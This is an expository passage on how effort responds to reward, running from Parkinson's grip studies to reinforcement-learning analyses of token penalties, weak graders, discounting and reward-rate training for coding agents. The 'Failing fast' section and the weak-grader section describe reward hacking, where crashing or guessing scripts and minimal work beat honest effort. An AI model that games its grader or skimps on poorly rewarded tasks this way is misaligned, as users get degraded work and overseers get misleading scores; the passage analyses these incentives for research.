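Banwinkler (2025), in *The Role of the Motivational Brain in Parkinson's Disease*, describes an experiment also published as *Putaminal dopamine modulates movement motivation in Parkinson's disease* (2024). Twenty-one patients in the early stages of the disease, all off medication, and 26 healthy people squeezed a handle for real-money stakes between €0.01 and €20. The harder they squeezed, the larger the share of the stake they won or avoided losing. Patients squeezed less hard than healthy people, especially for low stakes.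 Among the patients, those whose brain scans showed a greater loss of dopamine terminals in the putamen, a movement region deep in the brain, squeezed less hard, again most clearly for low stakes. The scans were taken on average about 30 weeks before the test.

In a similar grip experiment by Le Bouc and colleagues, which Herz and Brown discuss at length, patients off medication instead fell furthest behind when the rewards were high.

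A simple calculation suggests how both patterns could arise. In the handle example from the previous section, force f earns a reward of bf minus an effort penalty of kf², so the best force is b/(2k). Suppose the disease doubles k from 1 to 2, and nobody can squeeze harder than 10.

| Reward per unit of force (b) | Healthy person (k = 1) | Patient (k = 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
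| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gap widens until the healthy person reaches the limit, and then it closes. Two experiments that cover different parts of this range could therefore appear to contradict each other. The model is too crude to fit either data set, but it shows that a purely motivational deficit can appear to worsen as the payoff grows, then disappear when the payoff is large enough. Force alone also can't show whether the disease changed k or the value the patient placed on the money. If the disease left k unchanged and halved that value, every number in the table would be the same.

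### What stays slow when the reward is high

Bradykinesia is slowness of movement, which peak force does not measure. Many patients can squeeze almost as hard as healthy people but take longer to reach peak force. Le Bouc and colleagues also measured how quickly force built up, and found that it did so abnormally slowly in patients off medication, however much money was on offer. Their computational model had one parameter for how readily a motor command activates the muscles and another for how strongly money affects effort. The first correlated with the severity of patients' bradykinesia and the second with their apathy. Medication improved both. On this evidence, patients do have a motivational deficit, but it is not the main reason they are slow.

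The two problems also occur separately. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* reports that 19 patients moved their eyes about as fast as 22 healthy people did, but sped up less for larger rewards. According to Herz and Brown, some patients move much better after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes, but lose interest in their hobbies. In mice, *Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses* found that blocking fast dopamine release left movement intact but made the animals pursue rewards less vigorously.

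Herz and Brown also question whether slow movement saves energy. People normally move at close to the speed that uses the least energy, so moving much more slowly uses more, and patients burn more energy than healthy people when they walk. Patients are also slow to relax their grip. Letting go of a handle takes less effort than holding it, so reluctance to spend energy is a poor explanation.

Herz and Brown suggest another possible reason for the slowness, a general difficulty in switching between holding still and moving, which would explain why patients have trouble stopping as well as starting. The brain might treat the switch as too effortful, or patients may be unable to make it properly, and Herz and Brown concede that the two possibilities would usually look the same. They lean towards inability for at least part of the problem because patients' finger taps become slower and smaller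 with repetition. Effort could explain this only if the brain treated each tap as more effortful than the last. Fatigue might have that effect, so the argument isn't decisive.

Computational models offer some support to both sides. Nair, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, conclude that most models of behaviour treat bradykinesia as a reasonable response to a distorted view of a movement's benefits and drawbacks, with the patient either undervaluing time or giving effort too much weight. The review also covers models of brain circuits, in which losing dopamine strengthens the pathways that suppress actions and makes groups of neurons fire together 13 to 30 times a second. This rhythm is associated with slowness and stiffness, and both medication and deep brain stimulation reduce it. The excess suppression could be how the brain gives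 effort a high weight, but it could equally hold a movement back whatever the reward.

### What a payoff test can show

These experiments hold the task fixed, raise the payoff, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. For this to work, the payoff has to depend on the measured performance. Grogan, Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour*, found that medication sped up patients' eye movements when rewards depended on performance, but not when rewards were guaranteed.

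If performance returns to the level that healthy people reach for the same payoff, the patient was able to do the task and had been putting in too little effort. Full recovery does not show why, because the effort may have seemed too great or the original reward too small, and a threat may also help by raising general alertness. It also does not show that the patient was holding back on purpose, since Mazzoni and colleagues propose that the choice of speed happens outside awareness.

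Partial recovery shows that effort was part of the problem. The rest may be due to inability, or the payoff may still be too low, as it is for the patient in the table when b is 20. Raising the payoff again can help to tell which. Kojovic and colleagues quadrupled the pay per millisecond between their third and fourth blocks and saw no further improvement, which suggests that people had reached their limit, though the extra money may have meant little to them.

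No recovery at all is the hardest result to interpret, because the patient may be unable to do better or may not care about what is on offer. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, a study of 62 patients, those with depression accepted fewer offers of money for physical effort, mainly because the size of the reward mattered much less to them. An experimenter who offered only money could mistake such a patient's indifference for inability. Before concluding that someone is unable to do better, the experimenter should show that the payoff changes something else the person does, or try a different kind of payoff.

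The comparison with AI agents is limited because an agent has no dopamine to lose, no muscles to tire and no metabolic energy to spend on extra work. Effort has a downside for an agent only if training gave it one, for example through a penalty per token or a time limit. The Parkinson's studies are therefore not evidence that AI agents hold back effort. The logic of the payoff test still applies to agents, provided that their behaviour responds to the payoff at all.

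## When a reward-maximising agent should try less for a smaller reward

If an agent loses nothing by working harder, a small reward gives it no reason to do a poor job. Suppose a task gives a reward r for success, and careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 50%. With r = 1, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. With r = 0.01, they are 0.009 and 0.005. An agent that maximises expected reward should work carefully in both cases.

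In any task, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies each policy's expected total reward by that number, so the best policy is still the best. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives this proof, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such scaling preserves the set of optimal policies.

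The proof covers changing every reward at once, but a developer may lower the reward for only one kind of task. The conclusion still holds if each rollout contains a single task and the policy can treat different tasks differently, because the best overall policy then does its best on each task separately. It fails if the model is too small to do both kinds of task well, because the model should then devote more of its capacity to the kind with the higher reward. It also fails if the reward is exactly zero, because good and bad work then score the same.

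This analysis describes the best policy, which training may not find. Gradient updates can treat large and small rewards quite differently, as a later section explains. Still, a small reward doesn't fully explain why a reward-maximising agent would make little effort. Effort must also have some drawback for the agent, and the kind of drawback determines whether the size of the reward matters.

### A fixed charge per token

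The simplest effort cost is the one that Kleinman and colleagues write down, a charge λ for every token. If e tokens of work give a chance p(e) of success, the agent should maximise

$$r\,p(e) - \lambda e$$

This is the earlier problem of how long to think about a question, with the charge λ in place of the reward rate ρ. The agent should stop where

$$r\,p'(e) = \lambda$$

Here p′(e) is the extra chance of success from one more token. With the same diminishing returns as before, now written p(e) = 1 − exp(−e/k) so that a larger k means a task that needs more work, the best amount of effort is

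$$e^* = k \ln\frac{r}{\lambda k}$$

if r is greater than λk, and zero otherwise. At that point the chance of success is 1 − λk/r. The table uses k = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, so that λk = 0.1.

| Reward for success (r) | Best number of tokens | Chance of success | Expected reward minus token charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,303 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1,609 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 693 | 50% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 0% | 0 |

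The agent in the third row could succeed 90% of the time if it spent 2,303 tokens, but its average reward would then be 0.18, less than the 0.23 deduction for those tokens, so failing half the time is the better policy. Someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that the agent was worse at this task than at the one with a reward of 1, although the two tasks are equally hard.

Effort depends on r and λ only through their ratio, as the scaling result requires, so doubling the charge λ reduces effort exactly as much as halving the reward r.

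Low effort can also appear on a task that offers the full reward, if the task is hard enough. With r held at 1, the agent should spend about 3,500 tokens at k = 5,000 and succeed half the time, but at k = 10,000 it should not attempt the task. As difficulty increases, optimal effort rises to a peak of about 3,700 tokens and then falls. Kleinman and colleagues similarly argue that training with a fixed λ penalises complex tasks too heavily unless the reward also reflects their difficulty.

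The decline needn't be gradual either. Many tasks require some groundwork, such as reading the files, before there is any chance of success. Suppose the example in the table also needs 1,000 tokens of groundwork. For a reward of 1, the agent should still do the task, spending about 3,300 tokens in total. For a reward of 0.2, it should not start, because the groundwork alone is equivalent to losing 0.1 of reward, which it could not earn back. The break-even reward is about 0.31, where the optimal effort jumps from zero to more than 2,100 tokens. Two tasks with nearly equal rewards could therefore get very different amounts of work.

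The formula assumes that the agent knows p(e) or acts as if it did, and real agents may not. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studied language models that could gather more information, at a penalty, before committing themselves, for example by searching for documents before answering a question. The best stopping point depended on the chance of success and the penalty for each action. Even in these simple settings, agents failed to find it, whether the researchers had prompted them or trained them with reinforcement learning. They did better when the prompt gave them explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities. So e* is a standard to compare an agent with, but a poor guide to the exact number of tokens it will use.

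### When the grader misses the difference

A grader that barely distinguishes good work from bad has the same effect as low pay. Suppose that it passes good work with probability d and bad work with probability f. The expected reward for e tokens is then

$$r\,[\,f + (d-f)\,p(e)\,]$$

The term rf doesn't depend on effort, so it doesn't affect how hard the agent should work. The agent therefore faces the original problem with r(d − f) in place of r. If the reward is 1, and the grader passes 90% of good work and 70% of bad work, the agent should work as hard as it would for a reward of 0.2 from a perfect grader. It should use about 690 tokens, which produces good work half the time.

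Yet the agent's expected reward is 0.8, not much below the 0.9 it would get on a perfectly graded task with a reward of 1. The agent puts less than a third as much effort into the imperfectly graded task, but a developer who looked only at average scores would see no sign that it was poorly rewarded.

The research summary from the opening section is a more extreme case. Careful work raised the score of a hasty summary by only 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1, so an agent subject to this charge should add nothing to the hasty version. Raising r helps if the grader can detect some difference in quality. If it can't (d = f), no reward is large enough to make the extra work worthwhile.

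Without the token penalty, even a 0.02 difference in reward would be worth working for. An agent that finds the best policy therefore tries less only when a poor grader is combined with a penalty on effort.

### Discounting within a rollout

A developer can also shorten an agent's work by shrinking the reward as the rollout gets longer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every token of reasoning. The agent then maximises

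$$r\,\gamma^{e}\,p(e)$$

Since r multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on the best e. For the task in the table, with δ = −ln γ, the solution is

$$e^* = k \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\delta k}\right)$$

With γ = 0.9999, this comes to about 2,400 tokens and a 91% chance of success, whether the reward is 1 or 0.01. Under the fixed charge, the agent should use no tokens when the reward is 0.01.

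Discounting removes a percentage of the reward, about 0.01% for each extra token, so a small reward loses little in absolute terms. A fixed penalty per token removes the same amount from any reward. Ayoub and colleagues cite a standard result that a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. The difference cannot appear there because every correct answer receives a reward of 1.

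They also prove that mild discounting need not reduce accuracy. If the agent has a finite set of policies to choose from, there is a γ close enough to 1 at which the best one maximises the chance of success first and shortens the work only where that costs no accuracy. Stronger discounting can favour a quick gamble. In one of their examples, a sure route takes three or four steps and a risky route takes two. Suppose that the risky route succeeds 90% of the time, and that the sure one is equally likely to take three steps or four. The sure route is then better if γ is above about 0.93, and the gamble is better below that. (In the smooth example above, more tokens always help a little, so any discount costs some accuracy.)

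Accuracy also depends on which tokens are discounted. Ayoub and colleagues usually left the final answer out of the token count. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes shortened its answers by leaving zeros off long numbers.

The reward cancels out only when the rollout contains one task. If other tasks follow on the same clock, working slowly also delays their rewards, so the agent faces the same opportunity cost of time that determines how fast a rat presses a lever.

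### A penalty for departing from the original model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write and reason, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from it. The standard penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's probabilities differ from those of the original policy, π₀. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

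and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where y is a complete response and R(y) its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this step by step and describes the result as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same form in statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

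Under this formula, if careful work earns a reward of r and careless work earns nothing, the penalty allows the odds of careful work to grow by a factor of exp(r/β). Suppose the original model works carefully 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and β = 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises the share of careful work to about 45%. A reward of 0.2 multiplies them by 1.5, which raises it to only about 14%.

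The size of the reward matters because the penalty does not shrink with it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that scaling the reward and β together leaves the best policy unchanged, so a reward of 0.2 with β = 0.1 would bring careful work back to 45%. The same paper shows that adding a constant to the reward has no effect, so only the difference in reward between careful and careless work matters. With the summary grader's difference of 0.02, careful work would rise from 10% to 10.4%.

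Unlike a token penalty, this penalty applies to any change from the original model's behaviour, whether or not the change involves more work. If the original model was careful 90% of the time, that figure would stay at 90% with no reward and rise to 93% with a reward of 0.2. On tasks with small rewards, the penalty therefore keeps an agent close to its old habits, which may be good or bad.

The result also depends on keeping the original model as the reference policy. Ayoub and colleagues instead replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. They use the penalty because discounting can otherwise make a model collapse, so that it stops early and forgets how to reason. Updating the reference keeps each change small without tying the model to its starting point. If every round of training reached its optimum, the odds of careful work would be multiplied by exp(r/β) each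 time. With a reward of 0.2, careful work would reach 45% after five rounds and about 98% after fifteen. A small reward would therefore slow the shift to careful work, whereas with a fixed reference it would leave careful work at 14% however long training went on.

### Time limits and full contexts

Sometimes extra effort doesn't reduce an agent's reward until the agent reaches a limit. If it runs out of time, for example, it may lose the whole reward. A context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, can work similarly. When the window is full, the surrounding software may cut off the rollout before the agent answers, or drop the earlier part, which may contain the instructions.

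Kleinman and colleagues regard the fixed penalty as the right measure of performance, but they train with a length cut-off because of the penalty's effect on hard problems. The user asks for a certain percentage of effort, and the cut-off is that percentage of 2.5 times the average length of correct solutions to the same problem. A correct answer earns the full reward if it is shorter than the cut-off and nothing if it is longer. When correct solutions average 1,000 tokens, a request for 40% effort sets the cut-off at 1,000 tokens.

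With one task per rollout, a limit like this gives the agent no reason to try less for a smaller reward. It should use every token that helps and finish just in time. An agent that can't predict how long its work will take might leave some margin, but the best margin doesn't depend on the reward r either, because r multiplies both what the agent could gain by continuing and what it could lose.

This changes when several tasks share a limit, since tokens spent on one are no longer available for the others. Suppose that a rollout allows 3,000 tokens for two tasks of the kind in the table, one paying 1 and the other 0.2. The agent does best when one more token would add the same expected reward to either task:

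$$r_1\,p'(e_1) = r_2\,p'(e_2)$$

For these tasks, that means using k ln(r₁/r₂), or about 1,600, more tokens on the one with the larger reward. The agent should use roughly 2,300 tokens on that task and 700 on the other, almost exactly what it would choose with no limit but a penalty of 0.0001 per token. If the limit were below 1,600 tokens, it should use none on the second task. So if a developer put the bug fix and the research summary in one training rollout, with a shared token limit and a larger reward for the bug fix, maximising reward could mean skimping on the summary even without a penalty for using tokens.

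### Control costs in simulated robots

Researchers who train simulated robots have long subtracted an explicit penalty for effort from the reward. Most of the results below are from 2019 to 2024 and are no longer current, but they show how this penalty affects a trained agent.

A standard example is the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. According to Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation of this widely used practice environment, the robot receives a reward of 1 at each time step for staying healthy, which mainly means keeping its body at a normal height. The program adds the robot's forward speed and subtracts half the sum of the squared motor commands, along with a small penalty for hard contact with the ground. Commands range from −1 to 1, so running all eight motors at full force brings a penalty of 4 per step. Full force earns more reward than staying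 upright with the motors off only if it moves the robot forward at more than 4 metres per second. At half force the penalty is 1 per step, so the robot needs to move at more than 1 metre per second. An Ant that stayed upright for a full episode of 1,000 steps without using its motors would collect a total reward of 1,000.

An agent has no reason to limit its force if its reward doesn't penalise control effort. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), an agent trained without this penalty applied large forces and rapidly switched their direction. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) notes that applying full force at every moment can be optimal when actions aren't penalised, but warns that carelessly added penalties may lead to poor behaviour.

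A moderate penalty on power use can save a good deal of energy with a small loss in performance. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared policies for a four-legged robot that were trained with different weights on this penalty. With a weight of 0, the robot used 17.7 watts and missed its target speed by 7.9% on average. With a weight of 0.1, it used 16.2 watts and missed by 8.3%, and with a weight of 1, it used 13.7 watts and missed by 9.2%. Power use fell by almost a quarter between the weights of 0 and 1, while the differences in error were small compared with the variation within each policy.

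By the scaling argument, doubling the weight on effort has the same effect on the best policy as halving the rest of the reward. Experiments that vary the control cost therefore also test the effect of reward size, and in some of them the agent gives up altogether.

In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) trained agents to swing a hanging pendulum upright. The agents were rewarded only when the pendulum was up and penalised whenever they used the motor. With the penalty weight at 0, all the training methods succeeded. At 0.1, the usual method, which picks whatever looks best on average given what the agent has learned so far, succeeded only some of the time. At 0.2, its policy left the motor off, so the pendulum stayed hanging.

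Here the reward was large enough to justify work, unlike in the last row of the table. At a weight of 0.2, a method that favoured actions whose results might turn out well still swung the pendulum up and scored more than an agent that did nothing. The usual method had settled on a policy that was better than any slight variation on it, because a small push was penalised and earned nothing, and the agent had to make many pushes in a row before it received any reward.

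In another practice problem, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the top and loses 0.1 times the squared action at each of up to 999 steps. A car that pushes with an action of 1 throughout and fails scores −99.9, while a car that does nothing scores 0. At that force, reaching the top always scores higher than doing nothing, by 0.1 even on the last step, but an agent that has never reached the top has only lost points by pushing.

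The problem occurs with more than one method and more than one task. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) added action costs to several simulated tasks and found that SAC, a popular algorithm, struggled, especially with balancing a pole on a cart and with a two-legged walker. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reported that Dreamer, which learns from camera images, failed on two tasks once action costs were added. In both studies, agents did much better when training also rewarded them for trying things whose outcome was uncertain.

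Frequent feedback helps too. Curi and colleagues found that all their methods did equally well on a reaching task in which the reward rose smoothly as the robot's hand approached the target. When the agent earned reward only close to the target, the methods' performance differed again, most clearly when action penalties were high. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises starting with no control penalty and increasing it as needed, which lets the agent learn what earns reward before effort is heavily penalised.

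A large reward at every step, whatever the agent does, can make it try less, just as a high control cost can. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) shows that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this fails if the agent's actions can end the episode early. A walking robot's episode often ends when it falls, so a constant reward per step rewards it for not falling. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. Without a bonus, the simulated walkers tended to learn to fall forward, and when the bonus was too large, they learned to stand still.

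Inaction of this kind also occurs outside simulation. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a real radio-controlled car to drift into a parking position, with a reward that gave little guidance until the car was nearly there. With the standard method, the car learned the manoeuvre in one of five attempts and ended up staying where it started in the other four. With the version that rewarded exploration, it learned to park within 20 trials, so the car was capable of the manoeuvre.

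## Agents trained to save time and tokens

Researchers chose the control penalties in those experiments by hand, and a fixed penalty per token also has to be chosen by hand. A developer who wants an agent to work quickly can avoid choosing a number by penalizing time at the rate the agent could otherwise be earning reward. This is the same opportunity cost that sets how fast a rat presses a lever.

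*Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) applies the idea to agents that write machine-learning programs. If two programs score the same, standard reinforcement learning rewards them equally, even if one runs for five seconds and the other for ten minutes.

### Charging for time at the going rate

Tian and Yang train the agent to maximise its reward rate, the expected reward divided by the expected time:

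$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta]}$$

Here r is the reward for an action and δ is how long the action takes. A ratio is awkward to train on, because the value of one action depends on what the agent does with the rest of its time. The method therefore gives each action a *relative reward*,

$$\tilde r = r - \rho\,\delta$$

which subtracts what the agent would have earned in the same time at the rate ρ. Training then goes on as usual, with the relative reward in place of the reward.

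The right value of ρ is the rate of the best policy, which nobody knows until training finds that policy. Tian and Yang start with ρ = 0, look for the actions with the highest relative reward, estimate the rate those actions earn, and use it as the new ρ. Then they repeat the process.

Suppose task A gives a reward of 1 and task B gives a reward of 0.2. Each takes 10 minutes, they turn up equally often, and the agent can skip B instantly and without penalty.

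| Current ρ (per minute) | Relative reward of A | Relative reward of B | What the agent does | Rate it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | A and B | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | −0.4 | A only | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | A only | 0.1 |

At first ρ is 0, so nothing is subtracted for time and the agent does everything. Once ρ reaches 0.1, the rate from A alone, B's value net of time is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the agent skips it. A's net value is zero because it earns reward at exactly the rate ρ.

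Doubling both rewards doesn't change the agent's behavior. The rate from A doubles to 0.2, B is worth 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6, and the agent still skips B. Under a fixed penalty per token, the same doubling would have made the agent work harder on both tasks. When the penalty is the agent's own reward rate, it rises in proportion to the rewards, so the agent's behavior depends only on how B compares with A.

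This result also depends on skips taking no time. If the agent had to wait for the next task after a skip, B in this example would become worth doing once the wait exceeded 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

The objective can also make an agent careless with a task it isn't allowed to skip. Suppose it must answer every task, and a hasty answer takes 2 minutes and earns a tenth of the reward. The best policy is then to do A carefully and B hastily, which earns 1.02 in 12 minutes, or 0.085 a minute. After subtracting what the agent would earn at that rate in the same time, careful work on B is worth 0.2 − 0.85 = −0.65 and hasty work is worth 0.02 − 0.17 = −0.15. But if B were the only kind of task, careful work would earn 0.02 a minute and hasty work 0.01, so the agent should be careful. B and its reward are the same in both cases, but the agent neglects B only when it could be spending the time on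 A.

The option with the highest reward rate is not always the agent's best choice. In one of Tian and Yang's simulations, a slow option gives a reward of 1.8 in 2 units of time and a quick one gives 1 in 1 unit. If the going rate is 0.5 per unit, subtracting it for the time each option takes leaves 0.8 for the slow option and 0.5 for the quick one. The slow option is better because its extra unit of time adds 0.8 in reward, more than the 0.5 the agent would get elsewhere.

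Tian and Yang prove that the repeated re-estimation reaches the best possible rate in a finite number of steps if every estimate is exact and the agent's choices don't affect which situation comes next. With inexact estimates, they prove only that ρ ends up within a certain range, which widens as the actions' durations become more unequal. The scripts in their experiments could take from 0.1 to 600 seconds. With that spread, a 1% error in the estimates is enough to push the bottom of the range below zero, where it guarantees nothing. In simulations with simple choices, the method did about as well as, or better than, an older algorithm that has to compare every possible policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works for a language model.

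### Tests on machine-learning tasks

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark made from past data-science competitions. The model wrote a script, and a separate program ran it on two processors with a limit of 600 seconds (1,200 for four tasks with large data sets). The reward was the competition's score or, where that score had no fixed range, the share of past entrants the script would have beaten. Later prompts gave the model its best earlier scripts to improve, so each run produced chains of revisions.

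They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same model, prompts and method of revising scripts, but no time penalty. To estimate ρ, they fitted a statistical model to recent attempts, drew 1,000 plausible values from it and used the 95th percentile, presumably because they wanted the rate of the agent's best actions rather than its average ones. The penalty applied only to the time a script took to run, not to the time the model took to write it, though writing was limited to 2,500 tokens.

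Tian and Yang measured success by the average score that the chains had reached within a given total running time. They ran every task three times under each method and picked a final time budget for each task that covered 95% of the chains. At that budget, the agent trained on reward rate scored 19.2% better on average. This average covers 20 tasks and excludes those with the largest and smallest improvements.

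In one task, the agent had to work out which of three authors wrote a passage of horror fiction. An agent trained the ordinary way wrote a script that fitted 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The agent trained on reward rate used a much simpler statistical method that was both faster and more accurate, taking 5 seconds with an error of 0.469.

The 19.2% is harder to interpret because a comparison at a fixed time budget favours the agent that uses less time per attempt and can therefore make more attempts. That is a fair test of the method's purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent's final work would be as good if time didn't matter.

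The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss, or prediction error, of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Because the training program is long, Qwen3.5-4B only proposed changes to it, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote the code. Tian and Yang stopped any program that ran for more than 1,500 seconds.

In this test, the baseline was also rewarded for speed. Its reward was the negative of the time taken, plus a bonus worth 20 seconds for every 0.001 by which the loss fell below the target of 3.28. The test therefore compares two ways of rewarding speed, whereas the MLE-Bench test compares a time penalty with no time penalty. At the final time budget, the agent trained on reward rate had beaten the target by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline reached a loss of 3.273, which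 is 0.007 below the target, an 85.7% larger margin would mean a loss of 3.267. Each method had only two runs of ten training steps, so this result is much less certain than the one from MLE-Bench.

In both tests, each training run covered a single task. The agent learned to prefer quick scripts to slow ones for that task, but it had no better-rewarded task to switch to, so neither test shows an agent neglecting a poorly rewarded one. Testing the prediction from the example with tasks A and B would require a training run that mixed tasks with different rewards.

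### Failing fast

Penalizing agents for time created an exploit. A script that crashes earns no score, so its relative reward is −ρδ, which is closest to zero if the script crashes at once. Tian and Yang point out that a script that fails on its first line would then beat every honest attempt. This is because, as the last row of the table shows, even the best task has a relative reward of zero once ρ has reached the best available rate.

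Suppose the best script for a competition scores 0.9 in 90 seconds, so ρ is 0.01 per second. A slightly worse script that scores 0.8 in 100 seconds is worth −0.2. A script that crashes after 0.1 seconds is worth −0.001, so training would reinforce the crash over the working script. Like the free skip in the example, the crash lets the agent avoid the task in almost no time, but here the developer wants the agent to do the task.

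Tian and Yang therefore gave every failed script a reward of −10 and treated it as if it had run for the full time limit. In the example, the crash now gets a total reward of −10 − 0.01 × 600 = −16. The time penalty alone would put a crash below any working script with a score of zero or more, since no working script can run past the limit. The reward of −10, which the baseline also had, makes the difference much larger.

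A bad script that runs properly avoids both penalties. Many competitions use a score on which random guessing earns about 0.5. A script that guessed and finished in one second would earn 0.5 per second, fifty times the rate of the careful script above. An agent that strictly maximised its reward rate should therefore submit guesses. Tian and Yang's agent evidently did better than guessing, perhaps because its prompts asked for better results and because training gave a bonus of 0.5 to any script that beat all the saved ones. But the agent still has an incentive to do the least work that the grader will accept.

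An agent can also come to prefer quick work when its reward includes no penalty for time. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found this in a common training set-up where many copies of the agent run scripts at once and the training program updates the model as results come in. If the agent is equally likely to write a 10-second script and a 100-second one, the short script produces ten times as many results in any given period, so it has ten times the influence on the updates. Slow scripts are also more likely to hit the time limit and receive no reward.

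On a text-classification task, the agent's scripts became faster until it settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods scored better. The imbalance probably does most harm early in training, when many scripts still crash. Yang and colleagues gave complete failures a reward of −10, while working scripts generally scored between −1 and 1. Mediocre and good scripts therefore both earn far more reward than a crash, and training strongly reinforces whichever kind occurs more often.

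Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the script's running time, which cancels the advantage of short scripts. They report that the agent then stopped favouring fast solutions. So training may penalise effort even when the developer has put no token or time penalty in the reward.

### Training a model to follow an effort level

A time penalty, whether fixed or tied to the reward rate, gives the agent a single tradeoff between effort and reward, but users may want a quick answer to one question and a thorough answer to the next. Kleinman and colleagues trained their model, e1, to follow instructions about how much effort to use.

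The model trained on about 40,000 maths problems, each with an added sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort". The percentage ranged from 20 to 100. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a correct answer earned the reward only if it met the length cut-off from the previous section. Before training, the added sentence had almost no effect on how much the model wrote.

The cut-off adjusts to a problem's difficulty because it is based on the model's own attempts at that problem. Suppose correct solutions average 400 tokens on an easy problem and 8,000 on a hard one. At 60% effort, the cut-off is 1.5 times the average, which is 600 tokens for the easy problem and 12,000 for the hard one. A fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token, by contrast, would reduce the reward for a correct solution of average length by 0.04 on the easy problem and 0.8 on the hard one.

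At 20% effort, the cut-off is half the average length of correct solutions, so a correct solution of average length earns no reward. As the model learns to write shorter solutions, the average falls and the cut-off falls with it. Kleinman and colleagues found that solutions got steadily shorter throughout training. But accuracy rose at effort levels of 70% or more, which suggests that the original model had been writing a lot of text that didn't help.

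The e1 models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were trained from models that already wrote out long reasoning. To match the accuracy of the original models, e1 needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times fewer tokens, depending on the model and the set of problems. The smaller models saved more. The effort instruction also worked on law-school admission and science questions, although all the training problems were in maths. But on two general-knowledge and science tests, e1 was less accurate than the original model.

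The number of tokens e1 used depended on both the difficulty of the problem and the effort setting. At full effort, a 1.5-billion-parameter version used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. A 7-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern at effort levels of 70% or more, but not at low effort, where it wrote much less and got fewer answers right.

In a further experiment, Kleinman and colleagues varied the value of the task by replacing the percentage with a statement that a correct answer would earn between 1 and 5 points. Problems with more points had a longer cut-off. After training, the model wrote more and was more accurate when the prompt listed more points.

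A correct answer within the cut-off always earned a reward of 1, whatever the prompt said, so the model wasn't working harder for a bigger reward. It learned to use the points as a cue for how long its answer could be and still earn the reward. The experiment shows that training can tie effort to a stated value, but not that a model without such training would respond to points, or that this one would respond to a bonus described in some other way.

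They also tried a penalty per token equal to a constant divided by the number of points. By the scaling argument in the previous section, this gives the same best policy as keeping the penalty fixed and multiplying the reward by the points, so it is closer to a test of reward size. With a constant of 0.001, the model wrote more when more points were available, but its answers averaged under 2,000 tokens on every test and its accuracy suffered. With a constant of 0.0001, the number of points made no difference to how much it wrote. The formula for the best number of tokens predicts that points should affect length in both cases, so training with the smaller constant probably hadn't found the best policy.

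### What happens when the user turns the effort up

Many current models have a similar control, usually with named levels such as low, medium and high. Developers train it in different ways, and Sun and colleagues summarise what several companies have disclosed. Kimi K3's training penalised rollouts that exceeded a token budget set for each problem, which covered tool calls as well as reasoning. Inkling's reinforcement learning varied an effort value and penalised each token. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models that had each trained with a different length penalty. For these models at least, training penalised effort, which is one of the conditions under which a reward-maximising agent should do less work for a smaller reward.

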